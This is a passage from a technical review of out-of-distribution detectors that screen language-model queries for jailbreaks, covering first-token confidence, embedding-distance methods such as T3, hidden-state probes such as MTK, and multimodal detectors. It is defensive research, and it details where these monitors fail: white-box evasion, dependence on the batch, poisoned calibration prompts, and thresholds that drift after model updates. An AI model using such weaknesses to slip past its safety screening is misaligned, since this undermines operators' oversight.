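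FJD first adds a short instruction, such as "You are a good Assistant.", before the user's prompt. This tends to raise confidence on harmless prompts more than on jailbreaks. The method then divides the logits, the model's raw scores for each possible token, by a number τ called the temperature:

c(x) = maxₖ softmax( f₁(a ⊕ x) / τ )ₖ

Here a ⊕ x is the prompt x with the instruction a in front, and f₁ gives the logits for the first token of the answer. FJD flags the prompt if c(x) falls below a threshold, so 1 − c(x) is the OOD score.

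The temperature can change which of two prompts looks more suspicious. In an example from the paper, one prompt has logits of 10, 9 and 1, and the other has 10, 8 and 8. Their confidences are 0.73 and 0.79 at τ = 1, but 0.62 and 0.58 at τ = 2, because the higher temperature gives more weight to the second prompt's two low-scoring alternatives.

Chen and colleagues tested six versions of the open models Llama 2, Vicuna and Guanaco. The attacks included Cipher, 28 handwritten jailbreaks, and AutoDAN, which evolves readable prompts with a genetic algorithm. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC across the six models.

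| Attack | Perplexity | First token, no added instruction | FJD |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 0.70–0.82 | 0.05–0.89 | 0.75–0.96 |
| Cipher | 0.01–0.03 | 0.30–0.98 | 0.82–0.99 |
| Handwritten, conflicting goals | 0.49–0.53 | 0.43–0.92 | 0.80–0.97 |
| Handwritten, gaps in safety training | 0.68–0.69 | 0.49–0.92 | 0.79–0.95 |

The added instruction accounts for much of the improvement. On AutoDAN prompts for the smaller Vicuna model, first-token confidence had an AUROC of 0.16 by itself, 0.17 with the temperature, 0.79 with the instruction and 0.80 with both. The first two figures are low because Vicuna was usually more confident when answering a jailbreak, the opposite of what the method assumes. Perplexity did slightly better than FJD on AutoDAN prompts for the larger Guanaco model, with an AUROC of 0.77 compared with 0.75. Perplexity filters were also slightly better at detecting GCG's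 unreadable suffixes.

FJD takes almost no extra time because the model has to compute its first token anyway. Answering a set of harmless prompts with Llama 2 took 394 seconds without a detector, 396 with FJD and 412 with a perplexity filter. However, the added instruction changes the answers users receive. Answers with and without it had an average semantic similarity of 0.74, though Chen and colleagues consider the effect on quality minor.

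Chen and colleagues chose FJD's temperature using a training set that included jailbreaks, so the method still relies on attack examples. They also took their harmless and harmful prompts from different collections, and differences in style may have made detection easier. An attacker with full access to the model and detector could largely defeat the method. The six main models date from 2023 and answer directly. Many newer models write out their reasoning first, and the first token of that reasoning may be much the same whatever the prompt.

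## Scores from distance to known safe queries

An operator can also compare a new query with a collection of queries that the service should accept. A text encoder turns each query into an embedding, often a list of about a thousand numbers, and texts with similar meanings get embeddings that are close together. The OOD score is the distance from the new query's embedding to the embeddings of the accepted queries. This score can flag a fluent query on an unfamiliar subject, which a perplexity filter would probably miss.

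### Three ways to measure distance

The simplest score is the Euclidean, or straight-line, distance from the new embedding x to the average μ of the reference set. Mahalanobis distance also takes account of how the accepted queries spread around that average:

d(x) = √( (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) )

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies across the reference set and how strongly each pair of features varies together. The more accepted queries vary in a direction, the less distance in that direction counts.

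Suppose embeddings had only two features, how technical a query is and how long it is. Each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in the reference set. Technical queries to this service tend to be long, so the correlation between the features is 0.9.

| Query | Technicality | Length | Euclidean distance | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 2.83 | 2.05 |
| B | 1 | −1 | 1.41 | 4.47 |

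Euclidean distance ranks A as more unusual than B, and Mahalanobis distance ranks them the other way round. B is ordinary in either feature alone, but few accepted queries are both fairly technical and short. AdaptiveGuard uses Mahalanobis distance to decide when to retrain its classifier.

Both scores work poorly if the accepted queries form separate groups. Suppose half are about cooking and lie near (−3, 0), and half are about programming and lie near (3, 0). A query at (0, 0) is at the average, so both distances are zero, even though the closest accepted query is about 3 units away. A nearest-neighbour score avoids this problem by measuring the distance to the k-th closest accepted query. The software library behind DataEval's *OOD KNN* includes a detector of this kind, which by default treats 95% of the reference set as normal. An operator who kept that default would flag about 5% of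 ordinary traffic.

Safe queries rarely lie close to their average. In a normal distribution with 1,024 independent features, each with a variance of 1, almost every point lies between 30 and 34 units from the mean. Ganguly and colleagues found that most of 10,000 embeddings of safe instructions also lie in a thin shell around their average. A query at the centre of the shell would therefore be very unusual, but a score based only on distance from the average would rate it as the safest possible.

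### How T3 scores a query

Trust The Typical, or T3, scores a query by its immediate surroundings instead of its distance from a centre. It adapts an image method from *Forte* (Ganguly, Morningstar and colleagues, 2024). That method distinguished images of house numbers from images of animals and vehicles with an AUROC of at least 0.98. The likelihoods of a generative model scored 0.065 on the same task.

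T3 passes each prompt through three encoders, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, BGE-M3 and E5-Large-v2. For each encoder, it draws a ball around every prompt, just large enough to reach the k-th nearest neighbour. A reference prompt's neighbours are other reference prompts, and a new query's neighbours are the other new queries in the same batch. T3 then calculates four statistics for the query, where m is the number of reference prompts.

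| Statistic | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Precision | 1 if the query lies inside the ball of any reference prompt, otherwise 0 |
| Density | Number of reference balls that contain the query, divided by k × m |
| Recall | Share of reference prompts that lie inside the query's own ball |
| Coverage | 1 if any reference prompt lies inside the query's own ball, otherwise 0 |

Suppose three reference prompts lie on a line at 0, 1 and 3, and k = 1. Their balls have radii of 1, 1 and 2. A query at 1.5 is inside the balls around 1 and 3, so its precision is 1 and its density is 2/3. If the nearest other query in the batch is at 9, the query's own ball has a radius of 7.5 and contains all three reference prompts, so recall and coverage are both 1. If the nearest other query is at 1.6, the ball has a radius of 0.1 and contains no reference prompts, so recall and coverage are both 0.

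With three encoders, each query gets twelve numbers. T3 learns which combinations of these numbers are normal for safe prompts, using either a one-class support vector machine or a Gaussian mixture, which describes the data as a set of bell-shaped clusters. A query gets a high OOD score if its combination is unusual.

### T3's results

According to the paper's main text, T3's 40,000 safe prompts came in equal numbers from the datasets Alpaca, Dolly and OpenAssistant. An appendix also lists Anthropic's hh-rlhf, which Ganguly and colleagues elsewhere describe as containing extensive toxic content. If some of that content entered the reference set, T3 would have learned to treat it as typical.

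A smaller set may be enough, since the AUROC reached about 0.90 with 1,000 safe prompts. For the main tests on attacks, Ganguly and colleagues used another 15,000 safe prompts and compared T3 with harm classifiers, commercial moderation services and older OOD methods. The table shows AUROC on five collections of harmful requests and on OffensEval, a collection of offensive tweets. The fourth column gives the best result from any harm classifier or moderation service.

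| Benchmark | T3, Gaussian mixture | T3, one-class SVM | Best classifier | Nearest neighbour | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| AdvBench | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| MaliciousInstruct | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| HarmBench | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| BeaverTails | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

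T3 did best on offensive tweets and AdvBench, but at least one existing classifier was clearly better on MaliciousInstruct, HarmBench and BeaverTails. The last three datasets matter most for a chatbot because their prompts are requests for harmful help, whereas tweets are rarely requests.

T3's headline result is an FPR@95 of 2.0% on OffensEval, compared with 75.2% for DuoGuard, a small multilingual harm classifier. Perspective API, a moderation service, had 51.7%, and PolyGuard, another classifier, had 53.2%, although Ganguly and colleagues call DuoGuard the best baseline. Perspective API did slightly better than T3 on CivilComments, a collection of online comments.

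A more serious problem is that Ganguly and colleagues say they count harmful prompts as positive, but their figures fit counting safe prompts as positive. AdvBench has 520 harmful prompts, and every FPR@95 they report for it corresponds to a whole number of prompts out of 520. For example, T3's 15.77% is 82 out of 520. In another test, with 46 HILL attacks and 250 safe prompts, the reported 4.35% equals 2 out of 46 but can't be a share of 250.

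The figures are therefore almost certainly the share of harmful prompts that pass when the detector accepts 95% of safe ones. If so, T3 missed 2.0% of the offensive tweets and DuoGuard missed 75.2%, both at a false positive rate of 5%. This is a large advantage, but it doesn't support the paper's claim that T3 reduces false positive rates by up to 40 times. At that rate, T3 missed 16% to 17% of AdvBench, 59% to 67% of HarmBench, 59% to 68% of MaliciousInstruct and 78% to 88% of BeaverTails, depending on the version. A version of LlamaGuard that gives graded scores missed only 36% of HarmBench.

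### Harmful prompts that look typical

Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC below 0.5 on four of the five collections of harmful requests, so in those four it usually rated harmful prompts as more typical than safe ones. Several older OOD methods did worse. ViM, which measures how much of an embedding lies outside the main directions of variation, had an AUROC of 0.14 on MaliciousInstruct.

This is probably because many of these harmful requests are short, plain instructions, like most of the reference set. Harmless prompts vary more, and some contain long passages or code. Reversing ViM's score would raise its AUROC on MaliciousInstruct to 0.86, but the operator would need examples of attacks to know that the score needed reversing. Reversing it would also worsen detection of attacks for which ViM's AUROC was above 0.5.

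Poor adaptation may also have contributed. ViM and several of the other methods came from image recognition and need a trained classifier, so Ganguly and colleagues had to give them an artificial one that separated safe text from synthetic background data. Mahalanobis distance and nearest neighbours work directly on the embeddings, so the artificial classifier can't explain their results.

Mahalanobis distance did much better in a demonstration at the start of the paper than on the six toxicity benchmarks. In the demonstration, it had an AUROC of 0.944 on 10,000 safe and 2,000 toxic texts, compared with 0.733 for Euclidean distance. On the benchmarks, its AUROC was between 0.62 and 0.73. The safe texts in the demonstration all came from Alpaca, while the benchmarks used a mixture of safe sources. A reference set from one source is more uniform, which probably makes texts from other sources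 easier to detect.

### The other queries in the batch

T3's AUROC of about 0.96 on AdvBench is surprising because Mahalanobis distance scored 0.27 and nearest neighbours 0.42. By those two measures, AdvBench prompts lie closer to the reference set than most safe prompts do. T3 may detect them partly because it uses recall and coverage, which depend on the other queries in the batch.

Ganguly and colleagues derive a formula that shows how this works. For a batch of n queries, the expected recall of a query y is approximately

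recall(y) ≈ (k / n) × p_safe(y) / p_batch(y)

where p_safe and p_batch are the densities of safe prompts and of the batch around y. If a batch contains many similar attacks, p_batch is high near each of them. Their nearest neighbours are one another, so their balls are small and contain few reference prompts. Many AdvBench requests closely resemble each other, which would produce this effect.

It therefore matters how the researchers formed the batches. A poster by Ganguly and colleagues describes testing on a mixture of safe and unsafe inputs, as does the earlier work on images. The T3 paper reports 15,000 safe test prompts and up to 10,000 harmful ones per benchmark, but does not specify whether T3 scored them together.

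Suppose it did. In the invented service with three types of query, the rare type was 70 times as common among attacks as in safe traffic. In a batch of 15,000 safe queries and 10,000 attacks, p_batch for the rare type would be 0.6 + 0.4 × 70 = 28.6 times p_safe, so its recall would be about 1/29 of normal. If only one query in a thousand were an attack, p_batch would be 1.07 times p_safe, and recall would be only 6% lower than normal. The statistic would easily detect an attack of the rare type in the first batch but could barely distinguish the same attack from safe traffic in the second.

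Scoring the two groups separately would cause a different error. Safe prompts have an average recall of k/n, so a batch of 520 prompts would have almost 30 times the recall of a batch of 15,000, even if the texts were equally ordinary. The detector could then separate harmful from safe prompts partly by batch size.

One experiment tested T3 with some of its statistics removed. Across four tests, the full version had an FPR@95 of 0.1% to 1.6%, compared with 0.1% to 3.9% using only recall and coverage and 21% to 35% using only precision and density. Most of T3's advantage here therefore came from recall and coverage, the two statistics that depend on other queries in the batch. The setup must have differed from that of the main experiments, where the full version's FPR@95 on RealToxicityPrompts was at least 16.7%.

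A live service may have to score a query as soon as it arrives. A query alone in its batch has no neighbours, so T3 can't calculate its recall or coverage. Small batches are also a problem because recall changes with batch size. With k = 5, the average recall of safe prompts is 0.00025 in a batch of 20,000 and 0.16 in a batch of 32, so a detector trained on the larger batch would score safe prompts in the smaller one as highly unusual.

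An operator could compare each query with a fixed collection of safe queries instead of a batch. But p_batch would then be nearly equal to p_safe, and recall would be about the same for attacks and safe queries wherever both occur. Drawing the query's ball from the reference set itself would be worse, because the ball would always contain k reference prompts and coverage would be 1 for every query. Screening one query at a time would probably have to rely on precision and density, with a detection rate closer to that of the reduced version.

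### Running cost

T3 calculates three embeddings for each text and compares them with the stored embeddings of its reference prompts. For 40,000 reference prompts, with 1,024 numbers per embedding, the stored embeddings take up about half a gigabyte at 32-bit precision.

Ganguly and colleagues built T3 into vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, and used it to check answers about every 20 words as the model wrote them. On an NVIDIA H200 graphics processor, answering 500 prompts took 6.34 seconds without T3 and 6.44 seconds with it, an increase of 1.5%. For 5,000 prompts, the time rose by 6%, from 38.01 to 40.29 seconds. T3 added little time because it did much of its work while the processor would otherwise have been idle.

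The test protected OPT-125M, which is tiny by current standards. A larger model takes longer to answer, so T3's relative overhead could be smaller, but the model would also leave less spare capacity on the processor. T3's reference set contained only 1,000 prompts, and the nearest-neighbour search would require more computation with 40,000. The test measured speed, not how well T3 detected harmful text in batches of 32.

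T3 can also check finished answers. The table gives the time in milliseconds to check a whole batch.

| Detector | Batch of 8 | Batch of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| DuoGuard | 41 | 108 |
| T3, one-class SVM | 69 | 146 |
| T3, Gaussian mixture | 69 | 156 |
| PolyGuard | 256 | 374 |
| MD-Judge | 1,105 | 1,524 |

LlamaGuard took 677 milliseconds for a batch of 8 and couldn't process a batch of 64. T3 therefore needs less compute than classifiers built on large language models, though DuoGuard needs even less.

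Larger encoders would need more compute and may not improve detection. With an 8-billion-parameter encoder, T3's FPR@95 on OffensEval rose from about 2% to 28% for the Gaussian mixture and 40% for the one-class SVM. A 4-billion-parameter encoder gave similarly poor results. T3's absolute performance clearly depends on the encoder, though its advantage over other OOD methods may not, as Ganguly and colleagues conclude. An operator who upgrades the encoder should test the detector again.

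### Harm or dataset source?

In most of the T3 experiments, the safe and harmful prompts came from different collections, so the detector may have partly recognised their source or style. For example, the offensive texts in OffensEval are tweets, while the safe prompts are mostly instructions to a chatbot. T3's 2.0% on OffensEval could mean that it recognises offensive language or that it recognises tweets. Testing it on inoffensive tweets would help to distinguish the two. If T3 flagged most of those too, its OffensEval result would be little evidence that it detects harm.

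The same objection applies to T3's results in specialised fields. Its AUROC was above 0.99 for policy violations involving computer code and human resources, although the reference set contained only general instructions. Ganguly and colleagues take this as evidence that harmful content has a consistent geometric signature. But ordinary questions about human resources might differ just as much from the reference set, and the experiment included none from the same source. Similarly, the one-class SVM had an AUROC of about 0.98 in all 14 languages of one multilingual benchmark, but this could reflect either harm or a style common to the whole benchmark.

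The underlying method can distinguish images by source even when they show the same part of the body. In the *Forte* experiments, Ganguly and colleagues compared knee scans from two medical research projects, and the one-class SVM separated them with an AUROC of 1.00 in all three comparisons. The researchers attribute this to batch effects, which are small differences in how each project made its scans. This sensitivity helps a hospital check whether a model will work on its images, but a query-screening detector with the same sensitivity would flag harmless users who write differently from the reference set.

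Not every change of source has this effect. The same method had an AUROC of only 0.59 on ImageNet-V2, a photograph dataset whose creators closely followed the original ImageNet's collection procedure. The size of the confound therefore depends on how much the collection methods for the safe and harmful examples differ. T3 had an AUROC of up to 0.93 on OR-Bench, where the safe and harmful examples come from the same benchmark, but it did no better than chance on hh-rlhf.

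Ganguly and colleagues also tested T3 on WildGuardMix, which contains both harmful and harmless prompts. T3's AUROC was at most 0.89 on the part labelled by people. However, they again took the safe prompts from their own collections, so the test did not compare harmful and safe prompts from the same source. They also counted every prompt marked as adversarial as harmful, whatever its harm label. This could reward a detector for flagging a harmless request written in the style of a jailbreak.

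### Scoring the response as well

Some queries are hard to judge without seeing the model's response. "How do I kill a child?" may be a violent request or a programmer's routine question about ending a child process. In *PROOD*, Tint (2025) tries to resolve such cases by scoring the prompt together with the first part of the model's response.

PROOD starts from a written label, such as "harmful or illegal". A language model, Llama 3, invents 200 prompts that fit the label and 200 that don't, each containing a randomly chosen common word for variety. Llama 3 also answers the prompts. PROOD joins the embedding of each prompt to that of its answer, giving one long vector z, and fits a normal distribution to each group. The score for a new pair is

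s(z) = log p_label(z) − log p_other(z)

A high score means the pair looks more like the examples that fit the label. The score estimates the likelihood ratio in the Neyman–Pearson test. PROOD learns from examples of harm, so it is closer to a small harm classifier, although Tint calls it an OOD detector. It needs no real attacks, but it can only look for kinds of harm that the operator has named.

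A full covariance matrix for such long vectors would have more than 8 million entries, too many to estimate reliably from PROOD's 400 examples. A version with the full matrix failed completely. PROOD instead keeps only the variance of each feature and the covariance between corresponding features of the prompt and the response.

PROOD updates its score after each token of the answer. It stops once the estimated probability that the pair fits the label rises above 99% or falls below 1%, and it accepts the pair if neither happens within 20 tokens. If the query is harmless, the service can keep the tokens already written, so it wastes little computation, though the user may have to wait for those tokens.

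On AdvBench, PROOD had an AUROC of 0.979 and an F1 score of 0.934. The F1 score gives equal weight to precision and the share of attacks caught. COOD, an earlier detector that Tint applied to prompts alone, had an F1 score of 0.871. PROOD with COOD's scoring rule had an F1 score of 0.922, which suggests that the improvement came mainly from something other than the normal distributions, perhaps from using the response as well as the prompt.

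Tint's AdvBench test took its harmless prompts from another collection, SelfInstruct, so differences in source may also have raised PROOD's scores. PROOD's F1 score of 0.927 on OR-Bench is better evidence, because the harmless and harmful prompts come from the same benchmark, but COOD's score of 0.891 was fairly close. Some of the published figures for COOD are also inconsistent. Tint reports an FPR@95 of 7.8% and an AUROC of 0.821 for COOD on AdvBench, but a detector with that FPR@95 must have an AUROC of at least 0.95 × 0.922, or 0.876.

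It is also unclear what PROOD learns from the responses. Llama 3 probably refused many of the harmful prompts, both in training and in the test, and refusals are easy to recognise. If so, PROOD might work best on attacks that the protected model had already stopped. A successful jailbreak gets a cooperative answer, and its first 20 tokens may look much like those of a harmless answer. Testing PROOD only on jailbreaks that the model had answered would show whether the response helps detection when the model's safety training has failed.

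## Scores from the protected model's internal states

The detectors in the previous section convert text into embeddings with a separate encoder, which may not capture the meaning of a disguised request. The protected model has to represent that meaning in order to carry out the request. It computes a hidden state for every token at each layer as it processes a prompt, and these states may show that a request is harmful even when the wording hides it. Reading them takes little extra computation, because the model produces them anyway. However, only someone who runs the model can read them, which rules out a company that uses another developer's model through an ordinary API.

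### Where the signal lies

Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, looked for this signal in three models that accept images as well as text. At each layer, they trained a linear classifier to separate harmless inputs from plainly harmful ones. Its accuracy on new examples exceeded 90% as early as the fourth layer. They then tested the classifiers on jailbreaks, which the training data did not include. On average, jailbreaks got lower harm scores than plainly harmful inputs but higher scores than harmless ones, so the signal was weaker but still present. At individual layers, the scores of jailbreaks and harmless inputs overlapped by more than 40% on average.

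Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, compared jailbreaks with harmless prompts in eight text models. They reduced the hidden states at each layer to a few underlying patterns and trained a classifier on these. Jailbreaks differed consistently from harmless prompts even in base models, which have had no safety training, so the signal can't consist only of a tendency to refuse. Some of it may come from the form of jailbreak prompts, such as long role-play instructions, which harmless prompts can also contain.

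A layer can separate jailbreaks from harmless prompts well without being where the jailbreak takes effect. But in one model whose safety training had been removed, skipping the layers with the strongest signal blocked 78% of jailbreaks and preserved normal behaviour on 94% of harmless prompts. This is some evidence that those layers contribute to the attack.

### Labelled probes and OOD detectors

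A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's hidden states. A probe trained on labelled prompts, like Fomin's, is a harm classifier, whereas an OOD detector learns only which hidden states are normal for accepted prompts.

*TrajGuard* (2026) applies Mahalanobis distance in this way while the model writes its answer, measuring how far the hidden states are from those of harmless prompts. *Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) separates the part of the hidden state that represents how a prompt presents its goal from the part that represents the goal itself. Its detector learns the main directions in which presentation varies across about 1,200 harmless prompts, and flags a prompt if too much of its presentation lies outside those directions, with the threshold at the 95th percentile.

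Many detectors fall between the two groups, because their developers use harmful examples to decide what to measure. One version of the detector in *Hiding in Plain Text* uses harmful prompts to choose the best layer. The next method also needs harmful prompts, but no jailbreaks.

### Manifold Trajectory Kinetics

*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proposes MTK, a detector that compares a query with known prompts at every layer of the protected model. It starts with a bank of 800 benign and 800 malicious prompts. Most of the benign prompts are ordinary instructions, but a quarter are harmless requests that sound harmful. The malicious prompts are plain harmful requests. MTK runs these prompts through the model and stores the hidden state of each prompt's last token at each layer.

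For a new query, MTK ranks the 1,600 stored prompts at each layer by their distance from the query, nearest first, and averages the ranks of the ten nearest benign prompts. This average ranges from 5.5, when the ten nearest prompts overall are all benign, to 805.5, when all 800 malicious prompts are closer than any benign one.

An invented bank of three benign prompts (B) and three malicious ones (M) shows the calculation, using only the single nearest benign prompt.

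| Layer | Stored prompts, nearest first | Rank of nearest benign prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | M M B M B B | 3 |
| 2 | M M M B B B | 4 |
| 3 | B M B B M M | 1 |

This query's sequence is (3, 4, 1), while an ordinary harmless query might produce (1, 1, 1). Zhang and colleagues observed a similar pattern in jailbreaks. In one example, the jailbreak prompts were close to malicious prompts in the middle layers and moved towards benign ones in the later layers. They attribute this to a conflict between the harmful request and the surrounding text used to persuade the model to comply.

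The malicious prompts are essential to the method. Without them, the ten nearest benign prompts would always have ranks 1 to 10, whatever the query. Because the bank contains equal numbers of each kind, the average rank r at a layer is roughly

r ≈ 5.5 × (1 + p_mal / p_safe)

where p_mal and p_safe are the densities of malicious and benign prompts around the query's hidden state. MTK therefore estimates something like the likelihood ratio in the Neyman–Pearson test at every layer, with plain harmful requests standing in for jailbreaks. This also means that a very strange query can get normal ranks. If it is far from every stored prompt but slightly closer to the benign ones, its ranks will be low.

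### Isolation forests

MTK turns the sequence of ranks into an OOD score with an isolation forest, which it fits only to sequences from benign prompts. An isolation forest is a collection of random decision trees. To build each tree, the algorithm picks a random feature (in MTK, the rank at one layer) and splits the training examples at a random value of that feature. It splits each resulting group the same way until every example is alone or the tree reaches a maximum depth.

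An unusual example tends to end up alone after only a few splits. The standard score is

s(x) = 2^(−h(x)/c)

where h(x) is the average number of splits needed to isolate x, and c is the number expected for a tree of that size. MTK uses 500 trees with up to 512 examples each, for which c is about 11.6. A sequence that takes 11.6 splits to isolate scores 0.5, while one that takes only four scores 0.79.

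The forest treats the layers as separate features and ignores their order. Rearranging the layers in the same way for every prompt would not change how well the forest works, although Zhang and colleagues describe a trajectory through the model.

### MTK's results

On Llama2-7B, MTK's AUROC averaged 0.94 over ten kinds of jailbreak and was never below 0.92. Its means on Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B were between 0.92 and 0.95, although it scored only 0.84 on one attack against Vicuna. It had the highest AUROC of eight detectors in 31 of the 40 combinations of model and attack. The next best detector overall was SelfDefend, which asks another language model to judge each prompt. Its means on the four models were between 0.84 and 0.86.

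MTK detects fewer attacks at strict thresholds. It caught 93% of GCG attacks at a false positive rate of 5%, 74% at 1% and only 19% at 0.1%. An operator who refuses every flagged query and can tolerate a false positive rate of only 0.1% would miss about four-fifths of the attacks.

Performance also depends on the settings. On three of the attacks, replacing the isolation forest with a one-class support vector machine reduced the mean AUROC from 0.94 to 0.88. Using 200 prompts of each kind instead of 800 reduced it to 0.84, while using 1,600 of each gave 0.91. Zhang and colleagues made these comparisons on attacks that also appear in the main results, so those results may be slightly too high.

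The paper says that the bank and the test prompts come from different datasets, but it also lists AdvBench as the source of some of the bank's malicious prompts and of all the requests behind the test jailbreaks. A disguised request might be easy to detect because the bank contains its original wording. This overlap probably had little effect, because AdvBench worked no better than other sources in a separate comparison. With AdvBench as the only source of malicious prompts, the AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.89, depending on the benign prompts. With another collection, SafeRLHF, it was between 0.82 and 0.93.

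The models' age and size are a bigger reason for caution. All four date from 2023 or 2024 and have 7 or 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the strongest current models. Larger models with different safety training might process jailbreaks differently. The attacks in these tests were also not designed to evade MTK.

### Models that accept images

When a model accepts images, an attacker can put a harmful request in a picture or split it between the picture and the text. Liang and colleagues' Learning to Detect (LoD) looks for such attacks with their layer-by-layer classifiers. It keeps the layers where the classifier was at least 90% accurate and puts the harm scores from those layers in a list.

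LoD then passes this list of harm scores from across the layers to an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and tries to reconstruct it. LoD trains the autoencoder only on safe inputs, 320 in total, so it should reconstruct their score patterns well and unfamiliar patterns poorly. The reconstruction error is the OOD score. LoD needs plainly harmful examples to train the classifiers, but no jailbreaks.

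Across six attacks, LoD's mean AUROC was between 0.97 and 0.98 on each of the three models. It did worst on each model against an attack called MML, with an AUROC as low as 0.88. Performance dropped most when the autoencoder was given the raw hidden states instead of the harm scores. Much of LoD's success therefore depends on labelled examples of harm. For practical use, Liang and colleagues set the threshold at the 90th percentile of safe inputs. This would flag about one harmless query in ten, too many for an operator who plans to refuse every flagged query.

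Two other detectors for images and text use embeddings from CLIP, a separate model that represents images and text in the same space, instead of the protected model's hidden states. An operator can therefore use these detectors with a model available only through an API.

The first, *JailDAM* (Nian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), starts with written policies on harmful content. A language model turns each category of harm into 40 short concepts, such as "data breaches" for privacy. JailDAM measures how closely an input's text and image match each concept, and an autoencoder learns the pattern of matches for safe inputs. During use, JailDAM replaces rarely used concepts with features of new inputs that the existing concepts don't explain. Its results can therefore depend on earlier queries, much as T3's depend on the rest of the batch.

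JailDAM had an overall AUROC of 0.955 on three collections of attacks, but the paper gives two different results for the full method on each of two collections. On JailBreakV-28K, for example, the full method's AUROC was 0.947 in the main comparison. In a separate test of the replacement step, the AUROC was 0.873 with the step and 0.853 without it.

When Zhang and colleagues tested JailDAM, its mean AUROC was 0.63 for attacks on one model and 0.59 for attacks on another. A detector that reads only the input should give the same result whichever model it protects, so Zhang and colleagues may have used different inputs for the two models or changed how JailDAM worked. Either way, both results are far below the original figures, so the 0.955 is hard to rely on.

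The second method, *SelfGuard* (Jing, Guo and colleagues, 2026), learns from harmless pairs of images and text and from distorted copies of them. The distortions mismatch the text and image, insert a harmful concept, or add a template like those used in jailbreaks. SelfGuard treats matched pairs without such additions as normal. It needs no real attacks to train on, but its developers had to guess how attacks would differ from harmless inputs.

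SelfGuard's overall AUROC was 0.975 on the same three collections. Jing and colleagues also tested it on harmless inputs that they had made longer, more complex or more like templates. SelfGuard flagged 20% of these while catching 99% of attacks, and JailDAM flagged 35% at nearly the same detection rate. SelfGuard's high AUROC on ordinary test data is therefore a poor guide to how often it would flag harmless inputs from unusual users.

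In the main tests of all three detectors, the harmless and harmful inputs came from different collections, as in many of the text experiments. This may have made the attacks easier to detect.

### When the protected model changes

A detector that reads hidden states can stop working properly when the developer updates the model. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) found that fine-tuning often makes existing probes less accurate, while storing the model's weights at lower precision mostly doesn't. The signal that indicates harmful input is usually still present after fine-tuning, but its direction no longer matches the one the old probe measures.

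After a model is updated, a probe can still rank prompts well but have the wrong threshold. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained linear probes on 4,000 labelled prompts and set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. They then replaced the model with an updated version and left the probe and threshold unchanged. They tested 16 public updates, two of them also on a second dataset, making 18 cases.

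In the first nine cases, most of the updates turned a base model into a chat model. The false positive rate at least doubled in eight of the nine cases. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, although the probe's AUROC fell by only 0.006.

Most of the other nine updates started from a model that could already chat. The false positive rate at least doubled in two cases and fell by more than half in one. The table shows the four updates that were new releases of a chat model, the kind of update an operator is most likely to install.

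| Update | False positive rate, after ÷ before | Harmful prompts caught, before | After | AUROC, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 74% | 37% | 0.978 | 0.973 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct to 3.1 | 2.25 | 77% | 84% | 0.981 | 0.981 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct to Qwen2.5 | 1.03 | 74% | 70% | 0.979 | 0.975 |
| Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini | 1.17 | 73% | 74% | 0.978 | 0.977 |

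After the Mistral update, the probe missed most harmful prompts even though its AUROC changed only slightly. The Llama and Qwen updates also changed the default system message, which may have contributed to their results.

A model update can raise a threshold's false positive rate without changing how well the scores rank harmful prompts above harmless ones. Suppose harmless scores follow a normal distribution and the threshold flags the top 1%. If an update raises every score by one standard deviation, the same threshold flags 9.2% of harmless prompts, but AUROC doesn't change because the scores stay in the same order. Real updates also change how widely the scores spread. In the second group of cases, changes in the mean and standard deviation predicted the change in false positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of the 63 combinations of update and layer tested.

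An operator can repair the threshold by running stored harmless prompts through the updated model and taking the 99th percentile of the new scores. In the first nine cases, this brought the false positive rate back to within 2% of its target without any new labels. The stored prompts need protection, though. When Shire and Kim replaced ten of the 1,000 with harmful prompts that scored very highly, those ten made up the entire 1% of scores allowed above the threshold. The new threshold was therefore higher than every harmless score, and the probe caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

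Shire and Kim's main experiments used probes trained on labelled prompts, so they are only indirect evidence about OOD detectors. But a detector fitted to harmless hidden states has the same kind of threshold, and an update could affect it more, because a distance score responds to movement in any direction rather than only the one a linear probe measures.

Shire and Kim fine-tuned a Mistral model and found that the average hidden state of harmless prompts moved almost at right angles to the probe's direction. With each of the 4,096 features measured in standard deviations, this average moved 16 to 59 units. If the features were independent, nearly all harmless prompts would lie between 62 and 66 units from their average before fine-tuning. A shift of 59 units would increase their typical distance from the old average to about 87, so a distance detector with its old threshold would flag almost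 all of them. Real features are correlated, so the effect could be quite different, but an operator shouldn't assume that the old threshold still works.

After the protected model is updated, resetting the threshold might not be enough for such a detector, because its stored hidden states would also be out of date. For MTK, the operator should run all 1,600 stored prompts through the new model, refit the isolation forest and set a new threshold. This needs no new labels and little computing time. JailDAM and SelfGuard avoid this problem because they use CLIP's embeddings, which don't change when the protected model is updated.

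## Using the detector and the classifier together

An operator who runs both a harm classifier and an OOD detector gets two scores for every query and has to turn them into one decision. The operator can block a query if either score passes its threshold, or only if both do. They can also use the OOD score to choose which queries get a check that takes more resources, or combine the two scores in a single formula.

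### Blocking and routing

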